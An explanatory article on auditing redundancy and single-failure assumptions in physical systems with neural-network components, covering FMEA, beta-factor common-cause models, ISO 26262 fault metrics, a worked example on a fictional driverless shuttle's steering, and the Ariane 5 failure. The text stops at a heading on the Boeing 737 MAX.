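# Auditing redundancy and single-failure assumptions in AI-controlled physical systems

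## What a redundancy audit checks

Redundancy means duplicating parts of a machine so that it still does its job when one of them breaks. Airliners carry several flight computers, nuclear plants have several cooling pumps, and many automated vehicles have two ways of applying the brakes. A redundancy audit is an engineering review of whether the spare parts would help if a part failed. The reviewers list the ways each part can fail, trace each failure's effect on the whole machine, and look for anything that could disable a part and its spare together. They are trying to establish single-failure tolerance, which means that no single failure leads to the accident under study.

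### From sensor to actuator

A driverless electric cart that carries pallets around a warehouse might have two small brake motors, either of which can press the pads hard enough to stop the cart when it is fully loaded. Each motor is an actuator, a device that turns a command (here an electric current) into force or movement. The motor that closes a valve and the hydraulic jack that moves a rudder are also actuators.

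A chain of computing steps connects the camera on the front of the cart to the brake motors. Perception turns the image into a list of objects and their positions. Planning decides what the cart should do about them, such as slow to walking pace within four metres. Control converts that decision into motor current. Engineers can use a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data, at any of these steps. In perception, it typically misses or misplaces an object. In planning, it typically makes a bad choice from a correct list. In direct control, the network sets the motor current itself. If a single network goes straight from image to current, there is no list of objects or explicit decision to check along the way.

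*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains why machine-learned components are hard to certify, for a working group of aviation, rail and car engineers. It identifies two differences from ordinary software. Learning algorithms are stochastic, whereas classical algorithms are essentially deterministic, and the finished component's behavior depends more on data than on instructions. A reviewer can't find the rule "brake for a person" in a trained network by reading a line of code.

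A channel is one complete path from sensing to command. The cart described has one camera, one network and two motors, so it has a single channel in which only the motors are duplicated. If the network misses a person in the aisle, both motors receive the same wrong current. A second channel would need its own sensor and computer. The cart would have diverse redundancy if the second channel differed from the first in design, technology, data or supplier, for example by using a laser scanner with hand-written code.

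### Voting, stopping and carrying on

Two channels can disagree, so the designers need a rule for what the machine then does. The usual notation is "MooN" (M out of N), which means the safety action happens if at least M of the N channels call for it. Under a 1oo2 rule, either channel can stop the cart, which protects against one channel staying silent but causes more false stops. Under 2oo2, both must call for the stop, which reduces false stops but lets one silent channel block the brake. A 2oo3 rule tolerates one faulty channel, whether it calls for a stop wrongly or fails to call for one. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a guide from the 61508 Association, which supports users of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, derives general failure formulas for MooN arrangements.

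How many channels a machine needs depends heavily on whether it can safely stop. A warehouse cart can, so it needs only two channels that compare outputs and brake whenever they differ, without identifying which one is wrong. Engineers call this fail-safe design. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure. This is harder because the system must identify the faulty channel, which usually takes either a third channel to outvote it or a trustworthy self-check inside each channel. A car on a motorway falls between the two. It can stop, but its steering and brakes must keep working for the seconds it takes to reach a safe place.

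### One failure at a time

The standard tool for the audit is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each part can fail, what effects each failure has, how it can be detected and what compensates for it. Aerospace engineers formalized the method in the early 1960s, and the US Society of Automotive Engineers published a procedure in 1967. The best-known military version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A. The standards.ie catalogue entry *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A:1980* (1980) lists it as withdrawn, with the date 4 August 1998, but Ansys' software manual *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* still describes a preset for it, next to presets for the car industry's newer formats.

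The analyst takes one part, writes down its function, and works through a standard list of ways it could fail. The part might act too early, fail to act on time, act intermittently, fail to stop acting, lose its output, or deliver degraded output. If the part is a brake motor, for example, the pads might clamp while the cart is cruising, never move, or fail to release. The analyst then traces the effects of each failure from motor to brake to cart, and records how an operator would detect it and what would reduce its effect. The main purpose is to find potentially catastrophic failures early enough to design them out. The Department of Defense admitted in its foreword that this often had not happened, because the analysis was done late and separately from the design work.

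The standard's central instruction is to treat each failure as the only one in the system. It doesn't explain why, but two reasons are plausible. The first is that listing single failures takes much less work. A cart with 100 parts and three failure modes per part needs 300 rows, while a table of every pair of failures in different parts would need 44,550. The second is that if failures are rare and independent, two at once should be much rarer.

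The standard's single-failure rule has exceptions. If an operator has no way of noticing a failure, the analyst must add a second failure and examine their combined effect. If a part is a backup, the analyst must also assume the conditions that call it into use. The weak spot is the definition of a "single failure point" as an item whose failure brings down the system and for which neither redundancy nor an alternative procedure compensates. Adding a second brake motor therefore takes the first off the list of single failure points, but the table has no row for whether the same event could disable both. The standard also excludes software from its scope.

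### The two assumptions

Crossing the first motor off the list is sound only if two things are true.

The first assumption is that **channels fail independently**, so that their failure probabilities multiply. If E₁ and E₂ are the events "channel 1 has failed" and "channel 2 has failed", then P(E₁ and E₂) always equals P(E₁ | E₂) × P(E₂). Independence means that P(E₁ | E₂) = P(E₁), so the failure of one channel doesn't change the probability that the other has failed. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands would then fail together once in a million.

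The second is that **a failure is detectable at the part that failed, in time to act**. A broken motor winding meets this condition. The current drops to zero, the motor's own controller registers the drop, and the other motor takes over. If a cart moving at two metres a second needs one metre to brake and a person is three metres ahead, there is one second to detect the fault and switch over, so a check that takes two seconds is too slow. A network that reports an empty aisle when someone is standing in it does not meet the condition, because its message has the right format, arrives on schedule and looks like the thousands of true reports before it.

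### Shared causes and hidden failures

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels from one shared cause, such as a sprinkler flooding a cabinet that holds both of the cart's computers. Zio (2025), in lecture notes on dependent failures, gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as a real case. He distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading failures, in which parts share a load and the loss of one overstrains the rest, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. On the cart, a cascade would occur if one motor failed and the other overheated from doing all the braking.

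*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, observes that the term has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. The IEC 61508 definition requires concurrent failures of separate channels that lead to system failure. A definition from the nuclear industry also includes failures "within a short time interval" of each other. If damp corrodes one connector in March and its twin in May, the failures may or may not count, and an auditor who uses the narrower definition could leave them out.

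Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause, which is the basic thing that went wrong, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the channels have in common that lets the root cause affect them all. In their example, two pressure sensors read the fluid through the same small pipe. Solids in the fluid plug the pipe, and neither sensor can read the pressure. The solids are the root cause and the pipe is the coupling factor. The distinction is useful because a designer can address either one, by filtering the fluid or by drilling a second hole.

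A redundancy audit should check for couplings through design and maintenance as well as physical ones. PTC's *Common Cause Failures*, a help page for reliability software, lists mostly physical causes, such as vibration, overvoltage, corrosion, flood, lightning and dust. It also lists design defects and maintenance errors, which were the predominant causes in nuclear and aircraft records from before 1980. Rausand and Lundteigen include the same design, software, procedures and maintenance staff among their coupling factors. For learned components, the same training data is a natural addition.

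A latent failure stays unnoticed until another failure exposes it. Suppose a cart has two brake motors, either of which can stop it, and the cable to the second has corroded through. The first motor still handles every stop, so the cart runs for months without anyone noticing that it has no spare. When the first motor fails, the cart has no brake, even though it was designed to survive the loss of one motor. Safety devices are especially prone to latent failures because they are rarely used. A jammed relief valve, for example, looks the same as a working one until the pressure rises. The usual remedy is a proof test, which checks the part periodically for hidden faults.

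A functional insufficiency is a wrong output from a component in which nothing is broken. The term comes from ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on "safety of the intended functionality". It can occur in a system without a neural network. For example, an ultrasonic range sensor measures distance from the echo of a sound pulse. If the pulse glances off a slanted metal panel, no echo returns and the sensor reports free space. Nothing in the sensor is broken, and a new one in the same place would give the same reading.

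With learned components the condition is ordinary. Delseny and colleagues describe three errors that come with the learning process itself:

- *Approximation error*: the family of functions the engineers chose contains none that matches the true one.
- *Estimation error*: the training examples are only a sample of what the component will meet.
- *Optimisation error*: the training procedure settles on a function short of the best one available.

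All three remain in a component that works as built. Functional insufficiency threatens both assumptions because a spare of the same design will tend to go wrong on the same input, and the component will pass a self-test for broken hardware.

### The beta factor

Engineers put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that strike the other channels too. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then

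P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure. The second is the chance that both channels fail for separate reasons. With p at one in a thousand, the results are as follows.

| β | Shared failures, per million demands | Separate failures, per million demands | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 10 | 0.98 | 91,000 demands |
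| 5% | 50 | 0.90 | 19,600 demands |
| 10% | 100 | 0.81 | 9,900 demands |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 demands |

The first term usually dominates because a shared failure needs only one unlikely event, with probability βp, while a pair of separate failures needs two, with probability of about p². The shared term is therefore larger roughly whenever β exceeds p, which is nearly always true of good safety hardware. Poor channels can reverse the order. If p is 0.2 and β is 5%, the shared term is 0.01 and the separate one is about 0.036. The last row of the table covers two identical deterministic networks that receive the same image. Whenever one is wrong, so is the other, so the second network adds no protection.

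Adding channels does not get around this. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that a system with hidden failures will not respond when needed, where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in each channel and τ is the time between proof tests:

- for 1oo2: [(1−β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2
- for 2oo3: [(1−β)λτ]² + βλτ/2

The fractions come from averaging over the test interval. The chance that one hidden failure is present grows linearly from zero to λτ, so its average is half of λτ. The chance of two grows with the square of time, reaching (λτ)², so its average is a third of that. A 2oo3 system has three pairs that could fail, so its fraction is three thirds. The shared-cause term is the same in both formulas. With one failure per million hours, a yearly test and β at 5%, the 1oo2 system's average probability of failure is about 0.00024, and shared causes account for about 90%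 of it.

That equality is partly an artefact, since in this model a shared cause always disables every channel, while in practice it may disable only two of three. Channels of different kinds fit the model even less well. The usual fix is to give them one representative failure rate, the geometric mean, but Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the result may be unrealistic when the rates are far apart. It can even be impossible. If one channel fails once in a hundred demands and the other once in a million, the geometric mean is one in ten thousand. Taking 5% of that as the rate of shared failures gives five in a million, which would mean that the pair fails together more often than the better channel fails at all.

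The value of β is also less certain than the formula suggests. Analysts take it from expert judgement, field data or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the computing part and 1% to 10% for sensors and actuators. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary and are unexplained. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, gives 0.1% for the best marks throughout and 30% for the worst. One of its eight headings is "training", but this refers to staff training, so an analyst would have to count the fact that two networks learned from the same images under "similarity".

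The US nuclear regulator cautioned in a report on common-cause modelling for reactors that uncertainties in the modelling could also, in some cases, overstate the potential for common-cause failure. A β of 5% is best read as a placeholder for couplings nobody has identified yet.

### Fault trees and dependent failure analysis

Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works down to its causes, the reverse of FMEA, which starts from a part and works up. It joins causes with AND gates (all of these must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough), so it covers combinations of failures, which FMEA does not. In Rausand and Lundteigen's tree for their two pressure sensors, the top event is a failure to detect high pressure. An OR gate joins three branches: random failures of both sensors (themselves joined by an AND gate), the plugged pipe, and a miscalibration of both sensors. The second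 sensor protects only against the first branch.

Analysts summarise a fault tree by its minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of events that together cause the accident. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure. When analysts suspect a shared cause but cannot identify it, they represent it with a beta factor. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* replaces each basic event in a group of similar parts with an OR gate that combines the part's own failure with the group's shared failures.

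A fault tree contains only the dependencies that the analyst thought to include. Dependent failure analysis looks for the missing ones by checking parts that the FMEA and the fault tree treat as independent for common causes and cascading failures. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, requires this analysis where a design relies on independence. Aviation divides much the same work into three analyses. Zonal analysis examines parts located close together in one compartment, particular risks analysis traces the effects of a single outside event, such as a fire or a burst tyre, on everything it could hit, and common mode analysis looks for shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance.

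Suppose a warehouse cart has two full channels, each with its own camera, computer, neural network and motor. An analyst would check whether both channels draw on one battery, whether their cables run through one duct, and whether one technician calibrates both cameras on the same morning. The analyst would also check what the two networks learned from. If both learned from daytime photographs of the aisles, both channels could fail on the first night shift even with every part in working order.

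## A worked failure table for an actuator commanded by a neural network

The steering of a small driverless shuttle bus is a good subject for a full table because nearly every part of it has a spare. The shuttle and all its failure rates, coverage figures and scores are fictional.

The shuttle travels at up to 15 metres a second and has no steering wheel. Two electric motors sit on the steering rack, the sliding bar that turns the front wheels, and either motor is strong enough to steer alone. Channels A and B each have their own power supply, controller, motor and position sensor on the rack. Motor A steers while motor B stands by with its current off. If channel A shuts down, motor B takes over within a twentieth of a second.

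The single camera sends each image to both controllers, which run the same neural network with the same weights (the numbers learned in training). The network turns the image directly into a steering angle. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) discusses a real network of this "end-to-end" kind and recommends that ISO 26262 not encourage the approach. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components, but retraining an end-to-end network can rearrange whatever structure it has.

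The accident under study is the shuttle bus leaving its lane, either because the wheels turn when they shouldn't or because they stop responding. ISO's (2026) guidelines for steer-by-wire, which is steering without a mechanical link to the steering wheel, include preventing both failures among their five safety goals. The guidelines cover only manual driving, so an engineer could use these goals for the shuttle's motors but would find no requirements for the network's steering commands.

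### The columns

The worksheet in MIL-STD-1629A, the military FMEA procedure, has these columns:

- *Identification, item and function.* A number ties the row to a block diagram of the system. The function of motor B is "move the rack after channel A has shut down".
- *Failure modes and causes.* One mode can have several causes, and the analyst lists each independent one. A supply can lose its output through a blown fuse or a loose connector.
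- *Mission phase.* Losing the steering is harmless in the depot and dangerous on a bend. PTC's *Other FMEA Guidelines* gives the example of an aircraft's landing gear, whose failure does no harm in cruise.
- *Effects.* The analyst records the local effect on the part, the effect one level up (here, on the channel) and the end effect on the bus. If the end effect takes two failures, the row has to say so.
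- *Detection method.* This column covers how an operator would discover the failure, and how the operator would tell which part had failed. It also covers false readings from a broken indicator. The shuttle has no operator on board, so the controllers' software has to do this job.
- *Compensating provisions.* These are spare parts, safety devices, alternative modes of operation and operator actions. The analyst should also consider what happens if the operator responds wrongly.
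- *Severity.* Category I may cause death or the loss of the vehicle, II severe injury or major damage, and III minor injury or damage. Category IV means only an unscheduled repair.
- *Remarks.* If a Category I or II failure mode stays in the design, the analyst explains why that is acceptable, citing design features, tests, inspections and the history of similar equipment.

The Department of Defense put failure rates on a second worksheet, but they are easier to read alongside the rest of the table. The unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours. In each channel, the supply fails at 2,000 FIT, the position sensor at 1,000, the controller at 4,000, and the motor with its drive electronics at 3,000, for a total of 10,000 FIT per channel, or 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

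### Five rows

The table omits camera failures and, to save space, some columns. The phase in every row is driving at full speed. Each failure has two severity entries because PTC advises analysts to evaluate failures both with and without the redundant subsystem available.

| Failure mode | Rate (FIT) | Effect | Detection | Compensation | Severity with / without the other channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
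| 1. Supply A loses its output | 2,000 | Motor A goes limp | Voltage monitor | Channel B | III / I |
| 2. Position sensor A sticks at one reading | 600 | Motor A turns the wheels too far | Comparison with sensor B and motor A's rotation counter | Channel B | III / I |
| 3. A bit flips in controller A's memory | 3,000 | Controller A may compute a wrong angle | Error-correcting memory, checksum on the weights, comparison with controller B | Channel B | III / I |
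| 4. Motor B fails while standing by | 3,000 | None until channel A shuts down, then no steering | Start-up test | Motor A, which is still steering | IV / I |
| 5. The network computes a confident wrong angle from a valid image | No hardware rate | Both controllers request the same wrong angle | None | None | I / I |

The method is best suited to failures like the loss of supply. The voltage drops, a monitor detects it, and motor B takes over. The bus travels at most 75 centimetres without steering.

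The stuck sensor is less obvious because it still sends readings. Suppose the wheels are at 1° and the target is 3°. Controller A drives motor A until sensor A reads 3°, but the sensor is stuck at 1°, so the motor keeps turning and the wheels swing past the target. Motor A's rotation counter and sensor B both register the movement, so the software can outvote sensor A and shut down its channel.

A bit flip changes a single 0 or 1 in memory, and its effect depends on which bit changes. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Stray radiation can flip a bit without damaging the chip. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* still counts this as a fault, because it defines a fault as any failure of a circuit block to meet one of its performance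 specifications, including a failure caused by an alpha particle. Controller B still has the correct weights, so the two controllers compute different angles if the flip affects the output. The checksum then identifies the controller with the corrupted memory.

Motor B's failure is latent. If mechanics test the motor only every 4,000 hours, the average probability that it has already failed is 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,000 / 2, or 0.6%. Controller B can also send the motor a short pulse before each trip and check that the rack moves. If this test catches 90% of failures, the average falls to about 0.06%.

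The wrong-angle failure could occur as the shuttle approaches roadworks where contractors have ground off the old lane markings and left a pale scar that curves to the left. The image is sharp and well exposed. The correct angle is 0°, but the network computes 2° left with high confidence. At full speed, that angle moves a bus with three metres between its axles 1.3 metres sideways in the first second. Both supplies are working, and the checksum is correct because the weights are the ones the engineers installed. The two controllers compute the same angle to the last decimal place, and both position sensors show that the wheels have reached 2°.

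Salay and colleagues argue that failures of learned components need no new kind of failure analysis. A training fault can only raise the component's error rate, and the resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input, which is how most software fails. They are right that the wrong angle fits in the failure-mode column, but the columns to the right stay empty in this design. Adding a runtime monitor or a different second network to the shuttle could fill some of them.

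Developers do measure error rates on test images, but converting one into a failure rate for this table gives a nearly meaningless number. Suppose the network gets one test image in a million dangerously wrong. At 20 images a second the shuttle processes 72,000 an hour, which suggests 0.072 wrong images an hour, or 72 million FIT. But one wrong image among good ones barely moves the wheels. The shuttle leaves its lane when the network gets a run of images wrong, and errors come in runs because consecutive images are almost identical. The test images may also have contained no ground-off markings. Salay and colleagues note more generally that an estimated error rate carries only a statistical guarantee, and that even an accurate estimate may not match what the system experiences in operation.

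### Two beta factors for one pair of controllers

The beta-factor formula shows how much the second channel reduces the risk from broken parts. The channel's total failure probability is p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, and we assume that β, the fraction of failures that affect both channels, is 0.02.

- shared failures: βp = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour
- separate failures in the same hour: ((1−β)p)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

Shared failures are about 2,000 times as frequent as separate failures of both channels. The separate-failure figure assumes that no fault goes undetected for more than an hour. If motor B goes 4,000 hours between tests, the chance that channel A fails when motor B has already failed is 10⁻⁵ × 0.006, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is 600 times the separate-failure figure but still well below the shared one. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore look for couplings, such as a common battery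 behind the two supplies, before buying better motors.

Because p contains only hardware failures, none of this covers the wrong angle. Let q be the probability per hour that the network computes a dangerous angle from a valid image. When two identical networks receive the same image, β is 1, so the probability per hour that both controllers are wrong is q. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip maker Microchip, states more generally that basic redundancy can't prevent systematic failures.

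The easy mistake is to estimate a single β for the pair. An analyst who applied 0.02 from a hardware checklist to q would get 0.02q, which is fifty times lower than the correct value, q.

### Scoring the rows

Car makers have traditionally ranked the rows of an FMEA by risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

S is severity, O is how often the failure occurs and D is how hard it is to detect, each usually on a scale from 1 to 10. A failure that no test detects gets a D of 10, though many people expect the scale to run the other way. The software described in DSI's *Risk Priority and Criticality Calculations in FMECA* assigns that 10 automatically.

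Suppose the team rates the lost power supply 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives an RPN of 36. A worn bearing that makes motor A noisy might be rated 3, 4 and 3, which also gives 36, even though it is only a nuisance and the lost power supply could kill passengers if the backup didn't respond. The ratings are only rankings, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4, and their product has no unit. Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products.

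The wrong angle gets 10 for severity and 10 for detection, so its RPN is 100 times the team's guess for occurrence. A team that reasons "no part has failed" might choose 1 and get 100, while a team that has watched the network at roadworks might choose 5 and get 500. If the company acts only on RPNs above 100, the first team will do nothing about the worst failure in its table.

Ansys' manual also describes "Action Priority", a method from a newer guideline by the German and American car industries. It replaces the product of the three ratings with a priority level looked up from them, but the team still has to supply an occurrence rating.

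MIL-STD-1629A uses a criticality number, which starts from a measured or predicted failure rate:

Cₘ = β × α × λₚ × t

λₚ is the part's failure rate, α is the fraction of its failures that take this particular form, and t is the operating time. The β in this formula is not the beta factor. It is the probability that the failure, once it has happened, leads to the loss in question. The standard suggests 1.00 for an actual loss, between 0.10 and 1.00 for a probable one, up to 0.10 for a possible one and 0 for no effect. The names invite confusion, since the Ansys manual lists "beta-factors" among the inputs to its criticality calculation.

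In the standard's example, a part has a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours. Multiplying this by 1.5 for operating stress, 40 for environment and 1.2 for quality gives 7.2. Two of the part's failure modes are in Category II, with α values of 0.3 and 0.2. With β at 0.5 and a one-hour mission, their scores are 1.08 and 0.72, so the part's total for that category is 1.80.

For the shuttle, suppose the checks miss 3% of stuck sensors and 1% of bit flips, and that every miss ends in an accident. Over one hour, the scores are:

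- stuck sensor: 0.03 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.018
- bit flip: 0.01 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.030

The bit flip deserves attention first, even though the checks catch a larger share of bit flips. This comparison is more informative than the RPN, but its inputs are uncertain. The Department of Defense warned that the numbers depend on subjective judgments and should only indicate relative priorities. The standard's main source of electronic failure rates was another military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, which PTC describes as still heavily used although the US military no longer supports it.

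The formula doesn't work for the wrong angle, because λₚ is the rate at which a part fails and no part has failed. If the analyst enters zero, the criticality number is zero, however severe the consequence. The standard does allow analysts without failure-rate data to choose one of five probability levels, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". It defines each level as a fraction of the overall probability of failure, with "frequent" meaning more than 20%. But the analyst can't choose a level for the wrong angle without knowing how likely it is relative to all the hardware failures together, and they don't have that figure.

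### Diagnostic coverage and the ISO 26262 metrics

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, by rate, that the system's own checks detect. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) works through an example from electric power steering. The circuit that switches current to the motor fails at 28 FIT in a way that could steer the car unprompted. A check on the measured current has 90% coverage, so 2.8 FIT remain as "residual" faults, which can cause the accident alone. The other 25.2 FIT become dangerous only if part of the check, such as the relay that cuts the power, has also failed. The 90% figure assumes the check is working, so the analyst has to count failures of the check separately.

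ISO 26262 combines such figures for the whole system into a single-point fault metric (SPFM):

SPFM = 1 − (single-point faults + residual faults) / all faults

Each term is a failure rate. A single-point fault is one that no check covers. Motor B's current is off in normal driving, so only faults in channel A can cause the accident on their own.

| Part of channel A | Rate (FIT) | Coverage | Residual faults (FIT) |
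|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | 2,000 | 99% | 20 |
| Position sensor | 1,000 | 97% | 30 |
| Controller | 4,000 | 99% | 40 |
| Motor | 3,000 | 99% | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 120 |

Both channels together have 20,000 FIT, so the SPFM is 1 − 120/20,000, or 99.4%.

The targets depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The SPFM targets here come from *SG- Safety Goal*, a personal blog post, and the latent-fault targets from *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of personal notes. Since ISO (2018) lists updated target values among the changes in the current edition, anyone certifying a product should check these figures against the standard.

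| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Hardware failures that violate the safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 60% | 100 FIT (recommended) |
| C | 97% | 80% | 100 FIT |
| D | 99% | 90% | 10 FIT |

The shuttle passes the single-point metric at the strictest level. The metric counts a dead backup motor as harmless, however, because it takes a second failure to cause the accident. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* suggests that this is probably why the standard has a latent-fault metric (LFM) as well:

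LFM = 1 − latent faults / (all faults − single-point and residual faults)

Suppose nothing tests motor B, so all 3,000 FIT of its faults are latent. The checks on the rest of channel B have the same coverage as those in channel A and miss another 90 FIT. The LFM is then 1 − 3,090/19,880, or 84.5%, which fails ASIL D. Adding the start-up test that catches nine in ten motor faults cuts the latent total to 390 FIT and raises the LFM to 98.0%, which passes.

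These sums leave out failures of the start-up test itself. If the test fails, then motor B fails, then channel A fails, three failures have caused the accident. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) notes that most analyses under ISO 26262 consider no more than two failures, although the standard calls for more when safety depends on redundant mechanisms.

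Both metrics are ratios, so they don't show how often the bus would crash. The last column of targets addresses this with limits on the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same limits. The shuttle's residual faults total 120 FIT, twelve times the ASIL D limit, and the shared failures add another 200 FIT. If every part were forty times as reliable, those figures would fall to 3 and 5 FIT, and the shuttle would meet the limit with both ratios unchanged.

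The network could still steer the shuttle out of its lane at roadworks as often as before. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes a simulation tool that measures the SPFM by injecting one defect at a time and checking whether a safety function fails. There is no defect to inject for the wrong angle. *ACCESS* (2024), which describes a method for building safety arguments, automates the calculation with a query on the failure spreadsheet that returns "true" if the SPFM is above 0.9. For the shuttle's spreadsheet, the query would return "true" with or without the wrong-angle row, because a row without a rate adds nothing to either sum.

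ISO 26262 deliberately leaves out wrong outputs from unbroken parts, which ISO 21448 covers. ISO says the hardware part of ISO 26262 "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems. But a manager who sees 99.4% next to the words "single-point fault" may conclude that no single thing can steer the bus off the road.

An auditor could insist on assigning the wrong angle a failure rate and counting it as a single-point fault. To keep the original shuttle's SPFM at 99%, that rate could be no more than about 81 FIT, or one dangerous angle in 12 million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 37 million hours of driving without a dangerous angle, or just over four years for a thousand shuttles running day and night. As Salay and colleagues point out, training can produce a different network even from the same data, so after each retraining the engineers would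 have to justify carrying over the old hours or start counting again.

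## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Redundancy can fail even when programmers wrote all of a system's software and no machine learning is involved. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket lost its main and backup guidance units within a tenth of a second of each other. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after their software acted on a faulty sensor and did not use the working one on the other side of the fuselage.

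### Ariane 5's two inertial units

Ariane 5 took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The European Space Agency (ESA) and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an independent board to find out why. This account follows the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket steered by swivelling its engine nozzles. Its on-board computer calculated the nozzle angles from the rocket's velocity and attitude (the direction it was pointing). That data came from an inertial reference unit, a box containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the on-board computer could switch to it if the active unit failed.

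The trouble started in the alignment routine, which had no purpose in flight. Before lift-off, it works out how the unit is oriented, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, engineers let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

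The Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than three seconds after the first error. Times in this sequence are measured from the command to ignite the main engine.

1. At 36.7 seconds, the alignment routine in the backup unit tried to convert a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest number that fits in that format is 32,767, and the value was larger. The processor raised an exception, which is a signal that an instruction cannot be completed normally.
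2. The backup unit reported a failure, saved the details to memory and shut down its processor.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same for the same reason. The on-board computer had no working unit to switch to.
4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
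5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At about 39 seconds, the air loads tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

ESA's press summary *Ariane 501* (1996) describes the two failures as simultaneous. This is approximately correct, because they occurred less than one of the system's 72-millisecond data cycles apart.

The horizontal bias depends on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, the bias could not reach the limit while the routine was running. The routine failed on Ariane 5 about ten seconds before it would have switched off.

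### Why an overflow shut down a healthy unit

The specification for the inertial units required the processor to stop after any exception. This is sensible for a random hardware fault, such as a failing memory chip, because the unit's output is suspect and its twin is almost certainly healthy. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". When a software error caused an exception in both units, the rule shut them down even though their hardware was working.

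A beta factor estimated from hardware failures would have been badly misleading here, because the overflow was deterministic. On that trajectory, it would have stopped every unit running that software, however many the rocket carried.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but for the horizontal bias this was true only on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the assumption against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

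Testing could still have caught the error. The supplier tested the units rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody tested them on a simulated Ariane 5 flight. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The project had planned to feed simulated signals into the real units but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified. After the accident, a simulation that ran the units' software on the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

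The board's public report does not include the project's failure table. These two rows are a reconstruction from its account.

| Status | Failure and cause | Detection | Compensation | Effect on the rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the design | Active unit stops after a random hardware fault | Failure report to the on-board computer | Switch to the backup unit | None |
| Missing | Both units stop after the same software exception | Failure report to the on-board computer | None | Loss of the rocket |

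The detection entry is the same in both rows because each unit caught its own overflow at once. The assumption that failures are detectable where they happen held up well, but the assumption that the units would fail independently was wrong.

The board recommended switching off the alignment routine at lift-off and confining exceptions to the task that raises them. Either change would have saved the flight, because the software that calculated attitude was working. The board also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because a unit that keeps transmitting with a broken gyroscope can do more harm than one that stops, if the backup is working.

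Independently written software in the backup unit might not have helped. Experiments have shown that programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes, and both teams would have worked from a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory.

### One sensor for MCAS

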